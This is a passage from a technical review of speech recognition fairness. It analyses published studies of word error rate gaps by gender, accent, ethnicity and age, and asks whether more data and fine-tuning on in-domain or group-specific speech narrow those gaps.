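If a shortage of women in training corpora were the main cause of gender gaps, women should have the higher WER in most languages. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta. The test data were read sentences in 19 languages from Common Voice and Fleurs, and European Parliament speeches in 11 of those languages. Women had the higher WER in some languages and men in others, and which group had the higher WER in a given language could depend on the corpus or the model. On average, both models did better on women in Fleurs and in the parliamentary speeches, even though earlier studies had found a shortage of women in training corpora.

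Some of these reversals may be due to chance. In Yoruba, for example, Common Voice had recordings from only 14 men and 20 women. Attanasio and colleagues judged significance by drawing 1,000 random samples of recordings for each gender and applying a t-test to their averages. This test treats every resample as new evidence, so with enough resamples even a tiny difference becomes significant. The bootstrap interval that Liu and colleagues used doesn't have this problem.

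Pitch differed between men and women in every corpus and language studied, and loudness and speaking rate differed in most. Yet a regression on these three measures explained on average only 24% of the variation in the gender gap across languages, and 3% of the variation in WER between individual recordings. Measures of wording, such as the number of names and the mix of nouns and verbs, explained on average 9% of the variation in error rates. A difference in average pitch is therefore not enough to predict which gender a recogniser will transcribe less accurately.

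The gender gap in Common Voice was more closely related to how easily a speaker's gender could be identified from Whisper's internal vectors. Attanasio and colleagues trained probes to do this from the encoder's vectors, and compared the probes' accuracy with the gap. The correlation across the 19 languages was −0.65. Where the probes could tell men and women apart more easily, women's WER was lower relative to men's. This fits the idea that a network need not compromise between two groups' pronunciations if it can infer which kind of voice it is processing, but 19 data points from one model are weak evidence. Attanasio and colleagues mention erasing gender information from the encoder as a possible remedy, but the correlation suggests that this could widen the gap where women already have the higher WER.

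They also compared men with speakers who chose neither "male" nor "female" in Common Voice. WER was higher for the second group in most comparisons, by as much as 53% for SeamlessM4T in Catalan. But the Catalan result comes from eight recordings, and the largest set, in Spanish, had only 86.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the gender make-up of its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the direction of the gender gap in each language follows the share of women among the training speakers for that language.

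### More data and larger models on Fair-Speech

Adding data without choosing who supplies it is the more common way to improve a recogniser. Veliche and colleagues tested the effect on the 593 speakers of Fair-Speech. They compared a model trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed social media video with one trained on over two million hours, most of it transcribed by other recognisers, and they also tested a small and a large Whisper model. The table gives the relative gap between the worst-served and best-served groups for each attribute, recalculated with the lower WER as the denominator:

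| Attribute | Video, 29,800 hours | Video, over 2 million hours | Whisper small | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 76% | 36% | 147% | 105% |
| Gender | 78% | 51% | 158% | 105% |
| Ethnicity | 126% | 45% | 277% | 157% |
| Income | 45% | 61% | 97% | 76% |
| Native or non-native English | 27% | 1% | 69% | 62% |

The two-million-hour model had a lower WER than the 29,800-hour model for every group. All five absolute gaps shrank, and so did four of the relative gaps. WER fell from 14.2% to 4.9% for Black speakers and from 6.3% to 4.0% for white speakers. This is a better result than on Casual Conversations, where more video data hardly changed the relative gender gap.

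The extra data may not fully explain the narrower gaps, because the two-million-hour model is larger, with about 290 million parameters compared with about 50 million for the other video model. Every relative gap was also smaller in the larger of the two Whisper models, which differ mainly in size. Veliche and colleagues write that the gap between native and non-native speakers widened to 46.8% in the larger Whisper model, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. Their WERs of 6.11% and 3.78% give 38.1% by their method, slightly less than for the small model.

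The amount of training data is also a poor predictor of the size of the gaps across different families of models. The 29,800-hour video model had smaller relative gaps than the large Whisper model for all five attributes, although OpenAI trained Whisper on more than twenty times as much audio.

For the two-million-hour model, Veliche and colleagues also fitted the mixed-effects Poisson model, which allows for differences between individual speakers. Some gaps that had nearly closed in pooled WER reappeared. Black speakers' relative disadvantage compared with white speakers was 22% by pooled WER but about 96% by the Poisson estimate (confidence interval 75% to 122%). Native and non-native speakers had almost equal pooled WERs, 4.66% and 4.71%, but the estimated ratio between them was 0.82, with an interval that excluded 1 (0.71 to 0.94). If this ratio runs in the same direction as the gender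 ratio, non-native speakers had about 18% fewer errors per word.

A likely reason for the difference is that a few people with very high error rates can dominate a group's pooled WER, while the Poisson model estimates the rate for a typical member. If a few white speakers had very inaccurate transcripts, for instance, the pooled figures would understate the gap between typical Black and white speakers. Veliche and colleagues give no Poisson estimates for the 29,800-hour model, so the extra data may have narrowed the racial gap for typical speakers by much less than the fall in pooled WER suggests.

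Income was the only attribute where the relative gap widened. WER fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for people earning under $50,000 a year, and from 7.0% to 3.1% for those earning over $100,000. Only 41 speakers were in the top bracket, and the difference between them and the lowest earners was not significant in the Poisson model. The three income ratios also don't agree with one another. If middle earners have 1.2 times the WER of low earners, and high earners have 0.72 times that of middle earners, then high earners should have 0.86 times the WER of low earners, but the printed ratio is 1.14.

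### Gender or ethnicity?

The gender gap in Fair-Speech is unusually large. Part of it could be an effect of ethnicity, because men recorded many more of the Black speakers' commands than women did. Herron and colleagues examined this with a medium-sized Whisper model and two wav2vec-style models, one fine-tuned on audiobooks and one on Common Voice. In the uncorrected data, men's WER was roughly twice women's. Speakers aged 31 to 45 also had a higher WER than both younger and older adults, which is hard to explain by age-related changes in the voice.

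When the groups were matched on all the other attributes, the differences by gender and by age were no longer significant. Only ethnicity still had a significant effect, with recognition worse than average for Black speakers and better than average for white speakers.

Matching also helps to explain why non-native speakers can appear to have an advantage. All three models made more errors for Black native speakers of English than for any other group defined by ethnicity and first language. Black speakers are about 30% of the corpus, and they raise the average WER of native speakers. When Herron and colleagues separated native speakers by ethnicity, they found little consistent difference between the other native speakers and the non-native ones. The Poisson ratio of 0.82 doesn't account for this, because Veliche and colleagues modelled each attribute separately.

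Ethnicity probably can't account for the whole gender gap, though. The large Whisper model had a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and about 4.0% for everyone else. Suppose that men and women of the same ethnicity had equal WERs, that commands were of similar length, and that men recorded two thirds of the Black speakers' commands. Men's WER would then be 6.4% and women's 5.0%, a relative gap of 28%. Even if men had recorded all of those commands, the gap would be only 90%, compared with the actual 105%. Gender itself, another attribute or a few men with very high error rates must also have contributed.

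The reanalysis may have missed such a contribution. Herron and colleagues had removed the speakers with the most extreme error rates, and matching on every other attribute leaves few people in each comparison. They report that women had a much higher WER than men in some matched groups and a much lower one in others. A real but moderate gender gap could fail to reach significance under these conditions.

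### Accents in 2026

Current recognisers are far more accurate than those in the Fair-Speech comparison, but large differences between accents remain. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 open models on role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents. AppTek, a speech technology company, commissioned the recordings for the purpose, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. These are the results for seven of the models:

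| Model | Average WER | Lowest | Highest | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | 4.7% (Australian) | 11.1% (Scottish) | 136% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9.2% | 5.3% (Australian) | 12.4% (Singaporean) | 134% |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | 5.2% (Australian) | 12.9% (Chinese) | 148% |
| Canary-1B v2 | 11.2% | 6.6% (Australian) | 14.9% (Singaporean) | 126% |
| Granite 8B | 11.9% | 6.2% (Australian) | 18.8% (Singaporean) | 203% |
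| Granite 2B | 13.3% | 6.4% (Australian) | 19.1% (Singaporean) | 198% |
| Whisper large v2 | 16.0% | 9.3% (Australian) | 33.0% (Indian) | 255% |

Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller relative gaps, though no model's gap was below 125%. The correlation between average WER and relative gap is about 0.7, or about 0.5 without Whisper large v2, whose Indian English result is an outlier. Beck and colleagues conclude from two models, Canary and Parakeet v3, that the relative gap doesn't correlate with average accuracy. They report the gaps for those models as 26% and 48%, but the WERs in their table give 126% and 148%.

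Within the Qwen and Granite families, the larger models had lower average WERs than the smaller ones but almost the same relative gaps.

An accent's share of the training data probably does not fully explain its error rate. Averaged over the models, WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for speakers of general American English and 11.7% for British speakers, yet developers probably did not have more Australian speech than American or British. The ranking may reflect the particular speakers or their recordings, since most accents had only 10 to 13 speakers, who used their own laptops and phones. If WER varies among speakers with the same accent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula from Herron and colleagues gives a detectable gap of about 6 points for groups of ten, which is larger than the 5.5-point gap between Australian and British speakers. Picking the best and worst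 of 14 small groups also exaggerates the gap between them.

Commercial systems have accent gaps too. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), Hume AI, which sells voice technology, tested 40 open and commercial recognisers on audio from online videos. Among the systems with reported figures, the absolute gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.0 points for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. The hardest accents for many systems came from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people use English as a second language. On these accents, the ten best systems had WERs between 6.6% and 13.0%, compared with 4.4% to 7.0% for native speakers.

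The accent test is small, with ten clips for each of 23 accents. A Google model assigned the initial accent labels, and human raters then reviewed them. The result runs in the opposite direction from Fair-Speech, in which non-native speakers did as well as native speakers or better. But the groups are not comparable, because Fair-Speech recruited people in the United States, and nearly a third of them were Black. A gap between "native" and "non-native" speakers depends heavily on which speakers of each kind a corpus contains.

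Ayllon and colleagues also give a reason to distrust progress on public test sets. They silenced names and numbers in the recordings and checked whether recognisers still output the missing words, which would suggest that a model had memorised the test. They ran this and three related checks on 11 models from the Open ASR Leaderboard, and most failed at least one. If a model has memorised part of a test set, its WER there is a poor guide to how it will handle new speakers from any group.

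Private test sets are a partial answer. In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added unpublished recordings of scripted and conversational English in several accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Hugging Face initially left these recordings out of the default average word error rate, so a developer could rise in the default ranking without improving on any of those accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents on 6 November.

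Accurate transcripts may not ensure equal treatment when a model also judges what speakers say. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. Recognition errors could cause this gap if a model scores transcripts, and more training speech from Chinese and Nigerian speakers might reduce those errors. But a model that scores the audio directly could mark someone down for an accent even if it recognised every word.

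## Does fine-tuning on recordings from the test domain close the gap?

A developer who knows where a recogniser will be used can collect recordings from that setting and fine-tune on them, instead of adding more speech of every kind. If mismatch causes the gaps between speaker groups, fine-tuning this way should shrink them.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from the weights $\theta$ of a trained model. At each update, the algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of in-domain recordings and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. On average, one update is

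$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g \pi_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $\nabla L_g$ is the gradient of the loss on group $g$'s speech, and $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the in-domain data. The sum is the gradient of the pooled loss, so a correction that only one group needs is still weighted by that group's share.

Average error falls quickly because some corrections help everyone. If all the recordings have the same echo, for example, adapting to it lowers every group's loss.

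Some of these shared corrections have little to do with sound. For Casual Conversations, Liu and colleagues had transcribers write down every "um", every repeated word and forms such as "gonna". A recogniser trained on transcripts that left out hesitations gets an error for each one until it is fine-tuned to include them. Its WER then falls even if it recognises all the other words as before.

### Pretraining on untranscribed in-domain speech

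Transcribing in-domain recordings is expensive. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021), in *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, tested how much of the benefit comes from recordings without transcripts. They pretrained models on audiobooks, TED talks and phone calls in various combinations, then fine-tuned each one on ten transcribed hours from a single source. These are three of the results on phone calls:

| Pretraining speech | Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | WER on phone calls |
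|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks and talks | Audiobooks | 28.9% |
| Audiobooks, talks and phone calls | Audiobooks | 16.9% |
| Audiobooks, talks and phone calls | Phone calls | 10.8% |

Adding untranscribed phone calls to the pretraining data gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from having transcribed calls as well. Hsu and colleagues report 66% to 73% for a larger model. The model they compare it with had no pretraining, so pretraining on any speech might have produced some of that improvement.

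The phone calls also made the pretraining set bigger. In a separate test, Hsu and colleagues kept the set's size at 450 hours, fine-tuned on ten hours of talks and tested on audiobooks. WER was 23.1% when all the pretraining speech came from talks and 14.5% when half came from audiobooks, so matching the test domain matters as well as the amount of data. WER rose slightly to 15.7% when all of it came from audiobooks, perhaps because pretraining no longer covered the kind of speech used for fine-tuning.

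In all these tests the decoder used a language model trained on text from the test domain, so the improvements come mainly from better handling of the sound. Hsu and colleagues balanced their ten-hour fine-tuning sets by gender but published no results by speaker group. Their experiments therefore show that mismatch raises average error, but not which groups it affects most.

### The Casual Conversations experiment

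Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their four recognisers, the video models trained on 14,000 hours and on over two million hours. They used the corpus's own training split of 248 hours, which has about 10 hours from speakers with skin type I, 67 from type II, 59 from type III, 22 from type IV, 39 from type V and 52 from type VI. After 2,000 updates they tested each model on a separate 295 hours:

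| | 14,000-hour model, before | After | Two-million-hour model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall WER | 11.8% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Women | 9.8% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Men | 14.2% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Type I | 9.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Type II | 11.7% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Type III | 12.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Type IV | 12.6% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Type V | 11.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
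| Type VI | 11.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Gender gap, absolute | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 2.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Gender gap, relative | 45% | 42% | 37% | 42% |
| Skin-type gap, absolute | 2.9 points | 2.2 points | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Skin-type gap, relative | 30% | 33% | 35% | 34% |

All four absolute gaps shrank. Two of the relative gaps rose and two fell, none by more than five percentage points. The reason is that every group improved by a similar proportion, between 28% and 34% for the first model and between 13% and 16% for the second. If $R$ is the relative gap and $k$ is the fraction of a group's WER that remains after fine-tuning, then, as long as the same two groups stay worst and best,

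$$1 + R_{\text{after}} = (1 + R_{\text{before}}) \times \frac{k_{\text{worst}}}{k_{\text{best}}}$$

For the first model, 68% of men's WER remained and 69% of women's, so the relative gender gap hardly moved.

Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022), which announced the transcripts, reports that fine-tuning did not significantly reduce the gaps. But Liu and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the models before fine-tuning, so no published test shows whether any gap changed. The corpus has about 11 minutes of usable speech per participant, so the 11 test hours from type I probably come from only about 60 people. A bootstrap over the test speakers could test whether the gaps changed.

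The first model's skin-type gap rose slightly, from 30% to 33%, but these figures are also for different groups, because type IV had the highest WER before fine-tuning and type III had the highest afterwards. Relative to type I, type IV's disadvantage fell from 30% to 27%, while type III's rose from 28% to 33%.

The test split also doesn't resemble the rest of the corpus, which is a bigger problem. The 14,000-hour model's WER for type V speakers was 15.0% on the complete corpus, the highest of the six types, but 11.0% on the test split, the second lowest. If the figures for the complete corpus cover all 573 hours, as the published table indicates, type V speakers outside the test split must have had a WER of about 19%, compared with about 13% for type I. Meta AI reports that its recognisers did worse on people with darker skin, but on the test split types V and VI had a lower WER than types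 III and IV even before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show whether fine-tuning reduces that disadvantage.

It is also unclear whether the test speakers appeared in the fine-tuning data. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), who introduced the corpus in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, report about 15 videos per participant. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues say whether all of a person's videos are in the same split. If they aren't, some of the improvement came from learning particular voices and wouldn't carry over to other users. The training and test topics probably overlap in any case, because participants answered questions from a pre-approved list, according to Meta AI's *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021).

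### Do the remaining gaps have a deeper cause?

Liu and colleagues infer that "more fundamental underlying variables" related to speaking style contribute to the gaps, because the errors remained uneven even though the video data were already very varied and the fine-tuning data included every skin type. This result is good evidence against the explanation that the relative gaps exist mainly because the video models had never been trained on recordings like these. It is weaker evidence for a deeper cause, because the fine-tuning may have been unable to correct an older problem.

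The 248 hours are less than 2% of the first model's original training data and about 0.01% of the second's. If the original data had too little speech of some kind, 2,000 updates on the pooled loss may not have made up for it. We would expect near-proportional improvement if fine-tuning mostly corrected errors that all groups shared, such as those in transcribing "um". Longer fine-tuning, or a loss that gave more weight to the groups with the highest error, might have changed the gaps more. The corpus's licence forbids training with the group labels, which rules out the weighted loss.

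Unequal amounts of fine-tuning data are a less likely explanation. Type I speakers supplied 10 hours and type II speakers 67, but the first model's WER fell by 31% for both. Type I also had the lowest WER throughout. Liu and colleagues don't give the training hours by gender, but subtracting the test split from the corpus leaves 151 hours from women and 121 from men, so men's speech was not scarce.

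Differences in speaking style could keep men's WER higher no matter how closely the training data match the test data. If men hesitate and restart sentences more often, each "um" or repeated word is another chance for an error. Clipped or mumbled words are also harder to recognise, however much the model is trained. The transcripts include hesitations, so researchers could count them and check whether controlling for the count shrinks the gender gap.

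The variable underlying the skin-type gap is harder to identify. Meta AI suggests accent, but the corpus has no labels for accent or first language. In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) compared voices from the corpus using vectors from a speaker-identification network. Men's and women's voices formed the most distinct clusters, while skin tone poorly predicted which voices sounded alike. An acoustic cause is therefore more plausible for the gender gap than for the skin-type gap.

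Veliche and Fung also found that the gender gap depends on how a model is trained. Their baseline, trained on 22,000 hours of video, had a relative gap of 60% on the 295-hour evaluation set. When they retrained it with an extra input indicating which cluster of similar voices each recording belonged to, the gap fell to 45%. That is at least as large as the gap in Liu and colleagues' 14,000-hour model before fine-tuning.

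The strongest evidence for a persistent cause comes from Herron, Rossato and colleagues, who probed self-supervised encoders before and after fine-tuning them to transcribe Common Voice. Fine-tuning seemed to reduce the displacement between groups' phonemes, but the differences in scatter stayed about the same. This fits the idea that fine-tuning corrects consistent errors more easily than erratic ones. However, the test recordings came from the Sonos corpus, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning on in-domain data would have done.

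Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the audiobook model, which would have been an obvious test because it had by far the largest mismatch with Casual Conversations. If fine-tuning removed the roughly 20 points that the mismatch had added to both men's and women's WER, the relative gender gap would rise from 16% towards the 37% of the first video model. But the age gap might disappear, since the video models had almost none. Liu and colleagues published no results by age for the models they did fine-tune.

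### Dutch children, language learners and older adults

Researchers can't use Casual Conversations to match the recordings without also matching the speakers, because everyone is in the fine-tuning data. They can match the recordings alone with JASMIN-CGN, one of the corpora used in the Dutch comparison by Patel and colleagues. *Recording Speech of Children, Non-Natives and Elderly People for HLT Applications* (Cucchiarini, Driesen and colleagues, 2008) describes the corpus, in which people read aloud and talk with a machine.

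Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, took the nearly 59 hours recorded in the Netherlands and divided the speakers into four groups: native children and teenagers (7 to 16), non-native children (7 to 14), non-native adults (18 to 60) and native adults over 65. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They divided each group's recordings into ten parts.
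2. They fine-tuned a large Whisper model on eight parts from one group, for five passes through the data.
3. They used the ninth part to choose the most accurate saved version of the model and the tenth to test it. They also tested the model on the other groups.
4. They repeated this ten times with a different test part and averaged the results.
5. They did the same with all four groups combined.

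The table gives the average WERs, with the gaps calculated from them:

| Fine-tuned on | Native children | Non-native children | Non-native adults | Native older adults | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.1% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 28.7% | 16.0 points | 61% |
| Native children | 5.5% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 23.2% | 22.9 points | 421% |
| Non-native children | 21.8% | 13.1% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 13.0 points | 99% |
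| Non-native adults | 24.3% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 13.6 points | 97% |
| Native older adults | 23.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 9.1% | 20.1 points | 221% |
| All four groups | 5.0% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 9.0 points | 180% |

Fine-tuning on all groups cut each group's WER by at least 65% and nearly halved the absolute gap, but it tripled the relative gap. The non-native adults' WER fell to 33% of its original value, while the native children's fell to 19%. By the formula above, this multiplied the ratio of the adults' WER to the children's by about 1.7, from 1.61 to 2.80.

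The results for groups that were not in the fine-tuning data are more informative about mismatch. Fine-tuning on native children cut the WER of non-native adults from 42.1% to 28.4%, although the two groups differ in both age and accent. Fine-tuning on older native adults had almost the same effect. The next table averages the three models that were each fine-tuned on a different group from the one tested:

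| Group tested | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on another group | Fine-tuned on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native children | 26.1% | 23.0% | 5.0% |
| Non-native children | 38.5% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
| Non-native adults | 42.1% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Native older adults | 28.7% | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| Absolute gap | 16.0 points | 4.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Relative gap | 61% | 21% | 180% |

Fine-tuning on data from the same corpus but from other kinds of speakers reduced the relative gap by about two thirds. Much of the non-native speakers' extra error with the original Whisper model therefore seems to come from an interaction between the corpus and the speaker group. The mismatch explanation predicts this pattern, which didn't appear in Casual Conversations.

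Shekoufandeh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to handle the corpus's many short, spontaneous sentences. They add that non-native speakers had more room for improvement. That may explain why their WER fell by more percentage points than native speakers' WER, but the relative gap shrank only because it also fell by a larger proportion.

The transcripts may have contributed. They include words that speakers broke off, and Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Transcribing Children's Speech* that recognisers struggle to transcribe hesitations and other disfluencies word for word. If language learners break off and hesitate more than native speakers, a model that has not learned the corpus's transcription conventions will make more errors on their speech. Fine-tuning on recordings of any group would teach it those conventions. Runaway output is another possible cause. Shekoufandeh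 and colleagues had to deal with invented characters, but they don't break the errors down by type.

Adding a group's own speech cut its WER much further, most of all for native children, which widened the relative gap again. Native children supplied about 25 hours, twice as much as any other group, which could partly explain their larger improvement. Shekoufandeh and colleagues don't say that they kept each speaker's recordings within one part of the data split. If the same child was in both the training and test parts, or if several children read the same text, the 5.0% WER is too low an estimate for new children reading new texts. Speaker overlap doesn't affect the averages for models fine-tuned on another group, because the test speakers came from a different group.

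A fine-tuned model's low WER also may not carry over to recordings of similar speakers made elsewhere. Lathouwers and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on speech from JASMIN's native children aged 7 to 11. Its WER was 5.5% on that corpus but 70.4% on DART, which contains recordings of third-graders learning to read, made in noisier places. DART is also harder because most of its recordings are single words and about half contain a reading mistake. The fine-tuned model was still the best of nine on both corpora, so fine-tuning may well have helped on DART, but it didn't produce a generally reliable recogniser for Dutch children.

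### Other corpora and near misses

In-domain fine-tuning doesn't always help the worst-served group most. *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations* (2024) describes a test on recordings of autism assessments, in which an adult talks with a child. The researchers fine-tuned a large Whisper model on only the adults' speech or only the children's:

| Fine-tuned on | WER, children | WER, adults | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
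|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0% | 26.5% | 27.5 points | 104% |
| Adults | 46.0% | 13.1% | 32.9 points | 251% |
| Children | 46.3% | 13.2% | 33.1 points | 250% |

The choice of speakers for fine-tuning made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the model learned the characteristics of the recording channel. This is the most natural reading, although the model could also have learned the topics or transcript style of the sessions. A closer match to the recordings halved the adults' WER but cut the children's by only 15%, so both gaps widened. In JASMIN, by contrast, data from other groups had narrowed both. Perhaps the children's remaining errors came mostly from unclear speech, while the learners of Dutch spoke clearly enough to be recognised once the model had adapted to the corpus.

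The results for accents in EdAcc are more like those for the Dutch learners. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), plain fine-tuning cut Whisper's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7% and the difference between the best and worst accents from 114.0 points to 30.1. A 114-point difference means that at least one accent's WER exceeded 100% before fine-tuning, which can only happen when the model inserts words that weren't spoken. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from stopping these insertions.

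Data from the right language but a different corpus are a weaker substitute. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned a small Whisper model on about 430 hours of native adults from the Spoken Dutch Corpus, then tested it on JASMIN. For native adults reading the news in the original corpus, WER fell from 17.1% to 7.8%. The results on JASMIN depended on the speaking style:

| JASMIN speech | Non-native adults' WER, before and after | Absolute gap, before and after | Relative gap, before and after |
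|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 58.1% and 60.8% | 32.6 and 38.4 points | 128% and 171% |
| Talking with a machine | 73.1% and 58.3% | 32.5 and 22.0 points | 80% and 59% |

Training on the 430 hours made the recogniser slightly worse for non-native adults reading aloud. In Shekoufandeh and colleagues' study, by contrast, about 20 hours of native children's speech from JASMIN itself cut non-native adults' WER by nearly 14 points. The comparison is rough because the Whisper models differ in size and that study doesn't separate reading from conversation. Still, it suggests that training speech closely matched to the test corpus can help a poorly served group more than a large amount of other speech in the same language.

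Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned recognisers on Common Voice and tested them on Fair-Speech, so the fine-tuning data again came from outside the test domain. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. WER fell for every ethnic group, but the ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' WER rose at every pruning level they compared. They added the new weights to the language model and kept the Whisper encoder frozen, so the fine-tuning could not have made the encoder's vectors for Black speakers more consistent.

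## Does fine-tuning on the worst-served group's own speech do better?

In-domain fine-tuning uses recordings that match the setting where the recogniser will be used, whoever the speakers are. Group-specific fine-tuning uses speech from the group the recogniser serves worst, such as children or people with a speech disorder, even if it comes from a different setting. In the update rule for fine-tuning, that group's share $\pi_g$ rises to 1 or close to it, so corrections that only this group needs no longer compete with corrections for other groups.

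What happens to the other speakers depends on how far the groups' needs overlap. A small update computed on group $g$ alone changes the loss of another group $o$ by about

$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_o \cdot \nabla L_g$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, recognition improves for both groups. In the autism assessments, for example, fine-tuning on children's speech alone also halved the adults' WER. If the gradients point in opposite directions, recognition gets worse for the other group, and after thousands of updates the recogniser may do badly on speech it used to handle well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

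A fine-tuned model may also learn the test sentences. Speech from a small group is scarce, and collectors often have every participant read the same prompts. The model can then do well on new speakers because the sentences they read were in its training data.

### Learning without forgetting

Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, describe three kinds of remedy for forgetting. Developers can mix older recordings into the new data, add new weights for the new speech, or penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old speech. The penalty looks like this:

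$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning, $\omega_i$ measures how much the old performance depends on that weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ahadzi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Whisper model on ten successive batches of children's conversations with a virtual tutor, with some new children in each batch. Without a penalty to limit forgetting, WER on the test children rose from 21.4% after the first batch to 22.3% after the last. With the penalty, WER reached 21.1% by the fourth batch and stayed there, so the penalty may have stopped the model from learning as well as from forgetting.

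Updating the part of the model that most needs to adapt may also do the most harm to other speakers. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a multilingual recogniser adapted to languages including Lelepa, spoken in Vanuatu. Updating only the decoder gave a character error rate of 34.7% in Lelepa and a WER of 18.3% in English. Updating only the encoder gave a lower character error rate in Lelepa, 29.9%, but a higher WER in English, 31.3%.

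### African American English in voice searches

Google had a vast collection of voice searches but no labels for who was speaking African American English. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, got around this in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to distinguish African American English from other varieties. It learned from about 43 hours of African American English from CORAAL and YouTube, with Common Voice and other YouTube recordings as counterexamples.
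2. They ran the classifier on untranscribed searches from southern areas where African American English is common and from the 70 most populous metropolitan areas. They kept about 8.4 million utterances with a score of at least 0.7 out of 1, or 1.8% of the collection.
3. A recogniser with 600 million parameters transcribed these utterances.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller recogniser, with 120 million parameters, on the result.

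People transcribed the test recordings. In the southern test set, the African American English comes from the South and the mainstream English from regions where that variety predominates. In the city test set, both come from the 70 metropolitan areas.

| Test set | Fine-tuned on | WER, mainstream English | WER, African American English | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | Nothing | 5.2% | 6.5% | 1.3 points | 25% |
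| Southern | All selected speech | 5.2% | 6.0% | 0.8 points | 15.4% |
| Southern | Southern speech only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.6 points | 10.9% |
| City | Nothing | 4.3% | 6.6% | 2.3 points | 53.5% |
| City | All selected speech | 4.4% | 6.4% | 2.0 points | 45.5% |
| City | Southern speech only | 4.5% | 6.4% | 1.9 points | 42.2% |

With all the selected speech, the relative gap on the southern test set fell by well over a third without making recognition worse for mainstream speakers. The gap on the city test set shrank much less, and part of that reduction came from a slight rise in the mainstream WER. These are small differences between figures given to one decimal place, so rounding alone could put the 15.4% anywhere from 13% to 17%. Garg and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

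Fine-tuning on southern speech alone produced the smallest relative gaps, which Garg and colleagues take as evidence that careful selection matters more than quantity. On the southern test set, it gave African American English a lower WER than fine-tuning on city speech alone (6.1% against 6.3%), with about half as many utterances. But both groups had a higher WER on that test set than after fine-tuning on all the data, and the gap was smaller only because WER rose more for mainstream speakers. A developer who chose a model by its relative gap would therefore pick one that was worse for both groups.

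Pronunciation seems to account for some of the improvement. On two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both halves of the southern test set, WER for African American English fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, while the mainstream WER rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. In one utterance, the original model transcribed "car" as "cough", and the fine-tuned model transcribed it correctly.

The classifier limits how far the result applies. It found 94.7% of the African American English in a hand-checked test of 100 utterances, but only 30.6% in the full set of short queries. The same classifier chose the test sets, so speakers it tends to miss were scarce in both the fine-tuning and the evaluation data. These may well be the speakers whose English is closest to the mainstream variety. The machine-made transcripts are another weakness, because any dialect feature that the larger recogniser consistently gets wrong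 will also be wrong in the training data.

### A thousand hours of disordered speech

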